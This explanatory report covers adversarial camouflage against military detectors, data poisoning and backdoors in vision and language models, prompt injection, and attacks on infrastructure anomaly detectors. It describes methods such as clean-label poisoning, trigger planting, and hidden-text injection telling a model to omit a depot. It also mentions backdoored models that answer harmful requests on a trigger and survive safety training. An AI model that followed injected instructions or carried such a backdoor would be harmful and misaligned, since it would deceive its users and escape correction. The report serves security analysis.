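A newer paper looks at first like a second field test. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, computed new patches for the same kind of detector and found that a roof patch cut its average precision from 56% to 6% on the computer. For the physical side, however, their results table cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven values in it are the ones from 2021. The two papers therefore contain one set of outdoor measurements between them. (Shrestha and colleagues count Woo and Lee as an independent study that found a gap between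 digital and physical results, which makes the evidence look broader than it is.)

Shrestha and colleagues also ran a small physical test. They put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each one with and without its decal. A model photographed up close can look as large as a real truck seen from far away, so they converted each camera distance into an equivalent flying height. In 21 pairs of photographs, this height fell within the range they had simulated, and the detector found the vehicle in all 21 despite the decal.

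Zero successes in 21 attempts doesn't show that the simulation was wrong. The simulation had given a success rate of 12.1% for views from nearly overhead, and if that were the true rate, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.3%. The difference matters little to a crew using the decal, because it would fail at least 85% of the time either way. The only success in the session came at the closest range, equivalent to a height below 19 metres, where the simulation had also found the decal most effective. Shrestha and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Hartnett and colleagues, who tested printed patches on overhead detectors and concluded that the real-world threat may be lower than earlier work had suggested.

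### Covering a whole vehicle or a whole person

A pattern that covers the entire object stays visible from every side and gives stronger results. Lou and colleagues covered a 1:24 scale model of an Audi in printed stickers and photographed it from all sides at 20 to 50 centimetres, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres for a real car. They used YOLOv3 both to compute the camouflage and to test it. Average precision fell from 0.53 to 0.02 in simulation and from 0.91 to 0.28 in about 1,200 photographs. The printed camouflage was thus less effective than the simulated version but kept most of its effect.

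Two things limit how far this result applies to a real truck. The team had self-driving cars in mind and tested at the distances of a car's camera, but a surveillance drone is much further away. The detector also dates from 2018. When the team simulated the camouflage against two more advanced models that it hadn't used to compute the pattern, average precision fell from 0.94 to 0.67 on one and from 0.90 to 0.74 on the other. An opponent who doesn't know which detector a drone carries should expect results closer to these.

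Most computed patterns are garish, so people can easily spot a soldier who wears one to hide from the software. The Fraunhofer researchers tried to avoid this. Their program starts with irregular patches of colour from an ordinary camouflage palette. It can move the patches, which also changes their shapes, but it can't change the colours. The result looks much like the splinter camouflage that armies already use.

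They tested it on computer-generated people whose clothes they replaced with the pattern. The detector's average precision was 0.70 when the clothes had a random arrangement of dark night colours and 0.26 when they had the computed arrangement. With four other palettes, the computed patterns scored between 0.26 and 0.29. The effect carried over to other versions of the YOLO detector, although the most resistant version lost less than half as much precision as the average. The effect also depended heavily on coverage. When the researchers computed patterns as rectangles and pasted them onto people in ordinary photographs, the computed arrangement lowered average precision by at most 0.06 more than the random one. They have not yet printed any clothing, and they say they make no claim that the pattern works outside the computer.

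In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed a camouflage texture on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers, then filmed the wearer outdoors with a drone from changing distances and angles. In digital tests, the texture hid people 93% of the time from the detector used to compute it, but only 40% of the time from YOLOv3. When the team computed the texture without varying the person's size, the 93% dropped to 59%. The team describes the drone results as strong but reports them only as curves for five detectors, without exact rates.

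### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras are useful at night and in smoke, and hiding from them takes materials rather than ink. How bright a surface looks in a thermal image depends on its temperature and on its emissivity, which is how readily it radiates heat. Bare metal foil has a low emissivity, so it looks cold even when it is as warm as the person wearing it. A pattern of high- and low-emissivity patches therefore looks in a thermal image much like black and white paint in a photograph.

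Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, tested such patterns at China's National University of Defense Technology. On a standard set of thermal street images, their pattern hid 81% of pedestrians from the detector YOLOv5, compared with 5% for a random pattern. It hid only 24% from the newer YOLOv8. They then had people wear a version made from foil and insulating tape. Indoors, at distances of 2 to 8 metres, it worked 94% of the time, better than on the street images, probably because the conditions were easier. People at such distances fill much of the picture, and the background contains little else.

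The background made a large difference outdoors, and the team computed separate patterns for vegetation and buildings. The table shows how often each pattern hid its wearer.

| Pattern worn | In the field | In town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General pattern | 82% | 53% |
| Pattern computed for the field | 91% | 31% |
| Pattern computed for the town | 69% | 80% |

A soldier wearing the field pattern who walks from a wood into a village would thus be worse off than one wearing the general pattern. Chen and colleagues therefore built a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity changes with a small voltage, so the wearer can switch patterns. With the right setting, they measured 82% in the field and 56% in town. That is no better in the field than the fixed general pattern and only slightly better in town, probably because the panel has half as many cells. The panel works only in the long-wave infrared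 band, so the wearer would still be visible to a normal camera or a thermal camera for another band.

### Nets, dummies and a cardboard box

A detector can also fail when people move or disguise themselves in ways that its training images did not include. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) gives the best-known example. Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent days training a detector on US Marines walking around in front of it. They then asked eight Marines to reach the detector without being noticed, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree.

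This is a second-hand anecdote about one early system, but the reason for the failure is fairly clear. The detector had learned what people look like when they walk, and a moving box looks nothing like that. The Marines deliberately created a distribution shift, and they did not need access to the model, a printer or mathematics to do it. A person looking at the video would probably have spotted the trick at once. As with a painted truck, retraining the detector would help only until the next disguise.

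Militaries use the same principle on larger objects. In 2023, Russian crews covered the wings of parked bombers with car tyres. A person looking at a picture of the bombers can still recognise them as aircraft, but Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make this hard for computer-vision models, according to the defence news site The War Zone.

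A camouflage net hides an object from both people and software. It keeps information out of the image, so retraining the software cannot recover it. Some modern nets also reduce the heat and radar signals that reach sensors. Nets are less effective for large objects such as aircraft and ships, which are hard to cover quickly and often still have a recognisable outline when covered.

Decoys add false targets instead of hiding real ones. In August 2022, *The Washington Post* reported that wooden replicas of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks, according to Ukrainian officials. Russian drone operators had seen the replicas and passed on their positions. The replicas fooled people watching video, so this isn't direct evidence about machine learning. But a detector that judges only by appearance would have the same problem, because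 a good replica looks like the real thing.

Dummies also pay off without fooling anyone about the overall situation. Suppose an army has 10 real launchers and 30 dummies, and the enemy can't tell them apart but knows that most are fake. If the enemy fires 20 missiles at 20 different objects and every missile hits, it will destroy about 5 real launchers. Without the dummies, 10 missiles would have destroyed all 10. Other sensors can expose a crude dummy, because wood and rubber don't heat up or reflect radar as a truck does. Makers of inflatable decoys therefore add heat sources and reflective materials, which is the same race between deception and sensors that computed patterns face. (The law of war generally allows camouflage and decoys.)

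### Whether the computation is worth the trouble

Sceptics argue that computed patterns add little to older methods. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues had already proposed them in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) as an alternative to nets for large objects such as aircraft. The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and several universities, pointed out that if the software misses an aircraft, the image may never reach an analyst, so hiding from the software can be enough. They never tested a patch on a real aircraft, but they pasted both computed patches and random ones of the same size onto aircraft in overhead images, a comparison that shows whether computing the pattern helps.

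The table shows that result and two of the newer ones. All figures are average precision percentages from digital tests, and a lower figure means better concealment.

| Test | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft with a patch covering 1% of its box (Adhikari and colleagues) | 94 | 38 |
| Aircraft with a patch covering 4% of its box (Adhikari and colleagues) | 52 | 6 |
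| Car with a roof patch (Woo and Lee) | 20 | 6 |
| Person in night camouflage (*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*) | 70 | 26 |

In every row the computed pattern is clearly better, but its share of the credit varies. Without any patch, Woo and Lee's detector scored 56. A random roof patch brought that down to 20 and the computed one to 6, so simply covering the roof did more than two thirds of the damage. With the smallest aircraft patch, the random pattern did almost nothing and the computation did nearly all the work. (The random patch is a poor stand-in for a net, though, since a net covers the whole aircraft.)

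Shrestha and colleagues provide the sceptics' best evidence. In their simulation, four detectors missed 3% to 7% of vehicles with a computed decal and 1% to 5% of vehicles with an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. Depending on the detector, half to nine tenths of the decal's apparent success came from having any object there at all. This undermines many published success rates, because a study that doesn't test a plain marking can't separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of adding an object. Segmentation models behaved differently, and one failed on 13% of vehicles with the computed decal but only 0.1% of those with the plain marking.

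None of the physical tests described here includes results for a plain cover of the same size, so they don't yet show that computed patterns work better than a plain cover outdoors. The closest comparison comes from Lou and colleagues, who tested camouflages on a model car. The detector's average precision was 0.83 with one of the older camouflages and 0.28 with the new one. Strange paint alone therefore can't explain the lower score, at least at close range and against a detector that the team knew in detail.

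The sceptics are probably right that a net is the better choice for a parked truck and an unknown drone. But a moving truck can't stay under a net, and an army has to paint its vehicles and print its uniforms in some pattern anyway. If it can arrange the usual colours so that some detectors fail more often, the extra cost is close to zero, and even a small effect is worth having. A fairly modest experiment could show whether there is such an effect at the distances from which drones watch. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that detecting a success rate of 12% would take about a hundred pairs of photographs from a fixed position, ideally of a full-sized vehicle outdoors.

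## Poisoned training data, hidden triggers and injected instructions

An opponent who can influence a model's training can create a weakness in it, whereas a crew that paints its truck with a computed pattern has to exploit one that the detector already has. Data poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. If the misbehaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present, the model has a backdoor, which American agencies often call a trojan. Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which an opponent who needs no access to the training writes instructions into something that the model will later read.

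### Where an attack can enter

Suppose an army wants a model that finds trucks in drone video. Its engineers would probably download a network that somebody else had trained on public photographs, train it further on overhead images, pay a contractor to label the trucks, and add new images from the front as the war went on.

The public photographs are vulnerable because nobody can check millions of them, and because some collections are spread across many separate servers. When the web domain of one of these servers expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the pictures, while developers go on downloading from an address they trust. Will Pearce presented this method at a security conference in 2023. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of a programme on hidden triggers run by IARPA, the research agency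 of the US intelligence community.

A dishonest labeller could plant a trigger without altering any pictures, for example by labelling trucks correctly unless they have a red tarpaulin, and calling those buses. The trigger is then the tarpaulin, an ordinary feature of the scene. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that an enemy could infiltrate the contractors who supply training examples, though researchers know less about how practical this is than about tampering with the public web.

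The supplier of a downloaded network can plant a backdoor before the army's engineers see it, and may not be who the engineers think. Reese and colleagues mention a demonstration in which researchers offered a tampered model under a name resembling a genuine model's. They also report that the security company Wiz gained access to private models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, because the site did not separate its customers' data well enough. An intruder with that access could have changed the models' weights.

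Images from the front are a special case because the enemy partly controls what they show. It could paint the same yellow stripe on all its dummy trucks and wait for the other side to label them correctly as dummies and retrain its detector. If the model learns to treat the stripe as a sign of a dummy, the enemy can then paint it on real trucks. This scenario is hypothetical, but spammers have used a similar method to gradually shift what Gmail's filter treats as spam.

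### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

In the classic demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise American road signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, to the training data and labelled those pictures "speed limit". The network then reliably classified a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. On pictures without the sticker, its accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than that of a clean network.

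A buyer normally tests a model on images held back from training. The result is

measured accuracy = (1 − p) × A + p × B

where p is the share of test images that contain the trigger, A is the accuracy on images without it and B the accuracy on images with it. In an ordinary test p is zero, so B can also be zero without changing the result. Even if one test image in 10,000 happened to contain the trigger, a complete failure on it would cost about 0.01 percentage points. More test images of the same kind don't help, because the buyer would have to guess the trigger.

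Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored network, trained on US traffic signs, and retrained it to recognise Swedish ones, much as an army might adapt a downloaded network to overhead images. The retrained network's accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the sticker that triggered the backdoor was in the picture.

Attackers can choose a backdoor's trigger, which could be a big advantage in the field. The fine details of a computed patch blur when a drone flies higher, but a trigger could be a large, plain shape. However, *BadDet+* (2026) cites a finding by Doan and colleagues that backdoors built with digitally inserted triggers often respond poorly to real objects. One remedy is to put photographs of the real object into the training data. *DETOUR* (2026) used a mug, photographed from several angles and inserted at many sizes and positions,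 so that the trigger would work across distances and views. Earlier researchers used a T-shirt. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes research on backdoors in object detectors as still in its early stages, and a mug in front of a camera is a very different test from a truck seen from a drone.

NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, which documents one of the TrojAI tests, describes triggers that could make a detector change a label, delete a box, add a false one, or shift a box sideways by its own size. In one TrojAI example, a zebra with a patch disappears from the detector's output while the other zebras keep their boxes. If the box around a truck were shifted, a weapon that steered for the middle of the box would miss the truck and hit whatever was next to it.

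### One poisoned dog

Checking the labels seems an obvious precaution, but an early experiment showed that a correctly labelled image can also be poisonous. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used a network that told dogs from fish. They picked a target, for example one particular picture of a fish, and an ordinary picture of a dog, and computed a poisoned image x that solves this problem:

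minimise ‖h(x) − h(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the fish, b is the dog, and h(x) is the list of numbers the network uses to represent an image x just before it chooses a label. The first term brings the network's representation of the poisoned image close to that of the fish. The second keeps the image looking like the dog, so a person labels it "dog", and β sets the balance between the two terms. Retraining then moves the boundary between the two classes until the poisoned image is on the dog side. Because the fish has nearly the same representation, it usually ends up on that side too.

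Shafahi and colleagues repeated this 1,099 times with different targets, adding one poisoned image to about 1,800 clean ones each time. The network mislabelled the target in every trial, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Its accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2% on average, from 99.5%.

The conditions were very favourable to the attacker because the team retrained only the network's last layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training images and so could fit every image. When they retrained a whole network on another task, they needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020) later extended such attacks to networks trained from scratch. The attacker also has to choose the exact target image in advance, which is a bigger problem for military use because a drone takes a new picture of a truck in every frame. Even so, DARPA's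 *Future Program* (2025), a notice about plans to attack American battlefield AI in tests, cites the dog-and-fish paper for the "theoretical risks" of poisoning.

### About 250 documents

Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data, for example 0.1%, to poison it. Because these models train on so much text, such attacks looked impractical. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

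Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training text. 100 were too few to create the backdoor. With 250, models of every size wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that text would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

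Gibberish is easy to measure but not very useful to an enemy, who would rather have a model quietly leave a unit out of a summary. Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and used fine-tuning (the later, smaller stage of training) to make a model answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. More training on clean text weakened the German backdoor somewhat. But *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Reese and colleagues summarise, found that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training against attacks sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better.

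It is still unknown whether 250 documents would be enough for the far larger models that armed forces now use, but the trend gives no reason to think that size protects them. Anyone can put 250 pages on the web. Getting those pages past a developer's filters and into its training set is harder, and the experiment did not test that step.

### Looking for hidden triggers

TrojAI began in 2020 and aimed to inspect finished models when the buyer doesn't know how the supplier trained them. The test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research groups then wrote programs that ran on a government server and had to judge whether unseen models contained backdoors.

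Two approaches did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, usually by comparing them with those of known clean and backdoored models. It is fast, but it gets much worse as models grow. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small pattern that makes the model give a wrong answer on many inputs, much as an attacker computes an adversarial patch. If the method finds an unusually effective pattern, it reports a backdoor. But clean models also have patterns that fool them. In clean object detectors, such patches can succeed more than half the time, so the method has to distinguish planted weaknesses from natural ones.

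The test closest to military surveillance was the object-detection round of February 2023, in which some of the models were trained on aerial images. The best program, ODSCAN, scored 0.926 over the whole round, which also included synthetic road signs. This score, the ROC-AUC, is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more likely to be backdoored than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. A program with ODSCAN's score could typically catch about 85% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging about 15% of clean ones. Those rates are good when half the models are backdoored, as in the test, but an army with 200 models, one of them backdoored, would get about 30 false alarms and might still miss the backdoored one.

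For language models, four teams achieved a perfect score of 1.0 in a round with only 12 test models. The backdoors in that round were rather easy to find because they used fixed phrases. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". The evaluators then tried the four winning programs on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing, although weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier round with smaller language models. A weak backdoor may still be enough for an enemy that has many chances to use it.

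An army would also have less to work with than the TrojAI teams. It may have just one model and no clean copy to compare it with, while the teams received sets of labelled example models for each round. Many of the teams' programs became too closely fitted to these sets. Even when a backdoor is found, Reese and colleagues call its complete removal "still unsolved", since repairs can reduce a model's normal accuracy and still leave part of the backdoor.

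### Why a language model can't separate content from command

In a prompt injection attack, an enemy places instructions in text that a language model will read. For example, an intelligence officer might ask a model to summarise forty captured documents. The software joins the officer's request and the documents into one text, and the model writes the summary by continuing that text. If one document contains a sentence telling the reader to leave out the northern depot, the model may follow it as though the officer had written it. The enemy can hide the sentence from people by using tiny or white letters.

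Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by passing commands and data to the database separately. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the problem in language models may never be fixed as completely, because a model doesn't separate instructions from data and there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can put markers around the documents and train the model to prioritise the officer's request. This lowers the risk, but the markers are also tokens, and training only makes the model likely to observe them. Blocking known phrases doesn't work well, because an attacker can reword the instruction.

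The effect of an injection depends on what the model can do. If it only writes summaries, the enemy can make it omit a report, invent one or describe a site wrongly. An omission is particularly hard to notice because the officer asked for a summary to avoid reading all forty documents. If the model can also edit a target file, it might change a building's description or coordinates, and later users would find the false entry among the genuine ones. Target files also contain accidental errors, such as outdated records. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow.

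Many systems also search a large document collection for each question and add the most relevant passages to the prompt. US Air Force staff have asked for research on using this technique with their own data, according to Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*. A document planted in such a collection could affect the answer to every later question for which the system retrieves it.

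Liav Caspi, formerly of an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit, told Defense News that prompt injection is "like having a spy in your ranks". The US Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that limits which Army data a language model can reach. Caspi compares this to locking the spy in one room. Limiting access is a sensible way to prevent the theft of files, but it does much less to keep summaries accurate, because the model can still read a planted document among the data it is allowed to reach.

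### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public measurements, which come from a competition in late 2025. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, so buying a more capable model is not a dependable defence.

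These percentages are per attempt. If attempts were independent, an enemy who planted 200 documents, each with a 0.5% chance of working, would have a 63% chance that at least one worked. At 8.5% each, 20 documents would give an 83% chance.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for this kind of one-step attack. Participants saw the conversation before they wrote the injection, knew which action they had to cause, and could try again after seeing the model's answer. An enemy who leaves papers in a bunker has none of these advantages. But the rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a few skilled people achieved a large share of the successes. An intelligence service could practise on public models first, and some attack templates worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. The average may therefore understate how often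 a skilled and patient opponent would succeed.

None of the scenarios was military, but one is fairly close to intelligence work. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and an injection in a marketing email makes the model mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The same failure could remove a report of troop movements from an intelligence summary. Tests on real intelligence tools would be more informative, but *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI for analysing public sources, found no system paper that tested even prompt robustness (how well a system copes with changes in the wording of its input).

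The models in the competition are now about a year old. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organiser, Gray Swan, repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, with partners including the UK AI Security Institute and a US government centre.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have uploaded model files containing ordinary malware to public sites. The malware runs when someone opens the file and needs no hidden trigger. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by changing code, which shows the damage an insider could do. Prompt injection has also worked on widely used products. Defense News describes how a researcher made OpenAI's browser answer "Trust No AI" when a user asked about a document on horses. It also describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that may have allowed attackers to steal emails.

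There is no public case of an enemy using a backdoor or prompt injection to change a military target file or intelligence summary. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) is a perspective paper on language models that allies train together without sharing their data. It lists leaks of secrets, free-riding by partners, disruption and the spread of false information as potential harms of an injection. In early 2025 DARPA wrote that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on military AI in operational settings, and that the battlefield risk therefore remained unknown.

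Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that scans of public model collections using TrojAI's methods found no coordinated attack. This is mildly reassuring about crude backdoors, but it is little evidence about subtle ones, which the same methods often miss, or about classified models, which outsiders can't scan.

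## Machine learning in infrastructure that defence depends on

A model's wrong output can harm an army even when the model has no role in targeting. Drones, radars and command posts need electricity, fuel, spare parts and working networks, and engineers increasingly use machine learning to run or monitor these services. CSIAC, a US defence information centre, considers the weaknesses of machine learning "even more worrisome" as models enter critical infrastructure. Much of that infrastructure is civilian. A base may share a power grid with the neighbouring town and receive its fuel through a commercial port.

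### Where the models are

Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, generators and valves. In 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from the United States and six allied countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They report that some modern controllers already run small trained models, for example to balance loads or detect anomalies, and that vendors increasingly build models into their devices, such as models that predict changes in a grid's frequency. Language models are typically used on the business side, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

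The guidance also has a longer list of "established and potential" uses, but it doesn't distinguish between the two, and none is specifically military. The table below therefore separates documented uses, uses that appear only on CISA's list, and illustrations of what a model could do, which are not based on any particular deployment.

| Infrastructure | What a learned model can do | What a wrong output could cause | Status |
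| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power and fuel for bases | Balance loads, spot a failing generator or pump | A blackout, or a breakdown without warning | Documented in civilian industry; illustration for bases |
| Communications and satellites | Tell jamming from a technical fault | Crews repair a working antenna while the jamming continues | Illustration |
| Ports and logistics | Predict which parts will fail, forecast demand | Spare parts in the wrong place, grounded aircraft | Predicting failures is on CISA's list; forecasting is an illustration |
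| Air defence | Tell small drones from birds | A drone gets through, or a crew fires at something harmless | Documented |
| Missile warning | Sort the heat sources that satellites see | A false report of a nuclear attack | Illustration |
| Cyber defence | Flag unusual traffic or logins | An intruder goes unnoticed, or defenders lock out their own users | On CISA's list |

(Patriot air-defence batteries have shot down friendly aircraft, but under rules that people wrote, not learned ones.)

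To show how an operator should assess such a model, the guidance uses a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. The only risk in the example is replacing equipment too early. For a military base, a missed failure would be much worse than early replacement. Staff who trust the model may inspect the backup generator less often and not discover that it is broken until the grid goes down.

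### How a detector learns what is normal

Several of the uses in the table depend on an anomaly detector, a model that learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when new readings differ too much from it. Engineers usually train it on normal data alone, because a plant produces plenty of that and very few recorded attacks. In one common design, the autoencoder, the model squeezes all the sensor readings into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the readings from them. It can do this only if the readings are related to each other in the way it has learned. The anomaly score is

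s = average over all sensors of (rebuilt reading − actual reading)²

and the alarm sounds when s exceeds a threshold. Suppose a fuel depot has two sensors, one for pump speed and one for flow, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and flow normally equals speed. After a leak, speed is 0.5 but flow is only 0.3. If the model rebuilds both as 0.5, the score is (0 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.02. With a threshold of 0.01, the alarm sounds.

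Such a detector can miss a real fault for several reasons. Engineers may have set the threshold high to avoid false alarms. The fault may not change anything the detector measures. False readings may fit together so well that nothing looks wrong, for example if the flow sensor at the leaking depot keeps reporting 0.5. Or the training data may have included similar faults, so the model learned to treat them as normal.

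False alarms mostly come from distribution shift. A new pump, an unusually cold winter or a sudden rise in activity before an operation can produce harmless but unfamiliar readings. An opponent who can cause such readings might do so repeatedly, until operators ignore the alarm or switch it off.

Physical laws make machine learning in infrastructure harder to fool than image recognition. The voltages and currents in a grid have to obey the laws of electricity, and operators check this separately, whereas the brightness of one pixel places little constraint on the next. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) says that attack methods copied directly from image recognition are therefore not effective against power systems. Researchers have nevertheless designed false data that passes both the physical check and the learned detector. Water systems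 have a similar problem. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) reports that crude replays of old readings raised extra alarms unless they covered nearly all the sensors, but well-fitted false values for just 4 of 82 sensors cut the share of attack data that a detector caught from 68% to 12%.

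### Two tests of anomaly detectors

Most published results for these detectors come from simulators and public benchmarks. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares a simulated chemical process with a real test loop that circulates hot sodium and has 143 measurement channels. Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, altered recordings of normal operation to imitate nine kinds of cyberattack and ran 11 detectors on them. He allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is about three false alarms a day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds. A rate of 1% would mean about 29 a day, which few control rooms would tolerate for long.

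The table shows the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged. The classical detectors use older statistical methods, and the neural ones are small neural networks.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, real plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Small changes that look like an operator's | 100% | 1% | 100% | 12% |
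| Artificial oscillation in the flow | 100% | 34% | 6% | 1% |
| Old readings replayed as live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the real plant, the neural detectors flagged at most 12% of the altered readings in each of the nine disturbances. These rates are per reading, so a detector with a low rate can still reveal an attack. If it scores every reading and flags 10% of them, it will raise about 12 flags during an hour-long disturbance, and an operator who is used to three flags a day would probably notice. At 1%, it would raise about one, which would look like any other false alarm. No type of detector flagged any of the replayed readings, which were genuine when the plant recorded them and so contained little to detect.

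A detector's blind spots depend on what it measures. One of the classical detectors measures how fast readings change. It did no better than chance when readings were shifted by a constant amount, because the differences between successive readings stayed the same. It did worse than chance on frozen sensors, because their readings change less than those of a healthy sensor, which always has some noise. Detectors that compare the level of each reading caught the frozen sensors easily. An operator who runs several detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different things, even if one of them has the best average score.

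Blakely didn't tailor his disturbances to the detectors, so a determined opponent could do better than these attacks. The two processes also differ in ways other than one being simulated, so simulation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a buyer who had seen only the simulator results would have expected the neural detectors to catch all of the sensor drift, but on the real plant they caught a tenth of it.

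Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, studied the effect of contaminated training data. Using recordings from a water-treatment test plant, they trained 11 detectors on normal operation, then retrained them with some attack recordings mixed in as if they were normal. Such contamination can happen through sabotage or carelessness, for instance if someone exports a month of data and forgets that it includes an attack.

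The team measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were right. The best detector on clean data, a neural network that analyses sequences of readings, scored 0.88, but fell to 0.44 when the team added attack recordings equal to 1% of the normal data. Three other leading detectors, which compare each reading with its closest neighbours in the training data, lost more than half of their scores with the same addition. Principal component analysis, a statistical method that process engineers have used since the early 1990s, started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.05, even when the added recordings equalled 10%.

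The study covers only one plant, and the team set all the alarm thresholds with clean data, which an operator with a contaminated archive might not have. But its result supports the same conclusion as Blakely's. For a power station or fuel depot, the old statistical methods are probably the better default, and a vendor who proposes a neural network should have to show that it does better on the customer's own plant.

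### What the cyber agencies recommend

CISA and its partners give operators four principles: understand AI and its risks, consider whether the task needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. The agencies tell operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before they consider a new one. They are firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

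In the guidance, the agencies ask for human oversight mainly where a model acts on equipment. If a model only recommends maintenance, operators can review its recommendations through their usual approval process. If it changes how a plant runs, problems can grow before anyone notices. The agencies therefore want operators to limit such control unless a person is in the loop, and to add points at which a safety threshold or a separate sensor brings a person in. They also advise staff to check a model's output by other means, such as a thermometer, a voltage reading or their own senses. A separate sensor would help against several of the failures in Blakely's tests if the attacker can't alter it too.

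Operators should be able to return every process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and they should decide in advance how poorly the model must perform before they switch. Vendors should disclose which AI features a product contains and let the customer turn them off. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the model and the model has no standing access to the plant's network, to keep attackers from reaching the plant through the model.

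The agencies acknowledge that this plan has a weakness, because people who rely on a model can lose the skills they need to work without it. The fallback therefore gets weaker the longer the model works well. The agencies recommend training, which can slow this loss, but regular practice with the model switched off would probably be a better test of whether a base could run its own power supply by hand.

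The guidance is voluntary. It notes that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing rather than industrial plants, so operators who want to follow the guidance have few detailed standards to work from.

### How these failures differ from weapon failures

A missile that hits the wrong truck does instant, irreversible damage in one place, whereas most infrastructure failures develop more slowly and are easier to reverse. If a model's estimate of wear on a pump is wrong, the error may last for weeks before the pump breaks, which gives operators time to notice. They can often restart equipment, restore a network from a backup or switch to manual control. But some damage is permanent, such as a wrecked generator or the death of a hospital patient during a blackout.

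A targeting error kills people at or near the target, whereas a failure in a shared grid, port or water system hurts the army's own troops and the civilians who use the same service, and the harm can spread to other systems that depend on it. The harm may also be so indirect that nobody traces it to the model. If a convoy runs out of fuel because a model's forecast was wrong, investigators may blame bad planning.

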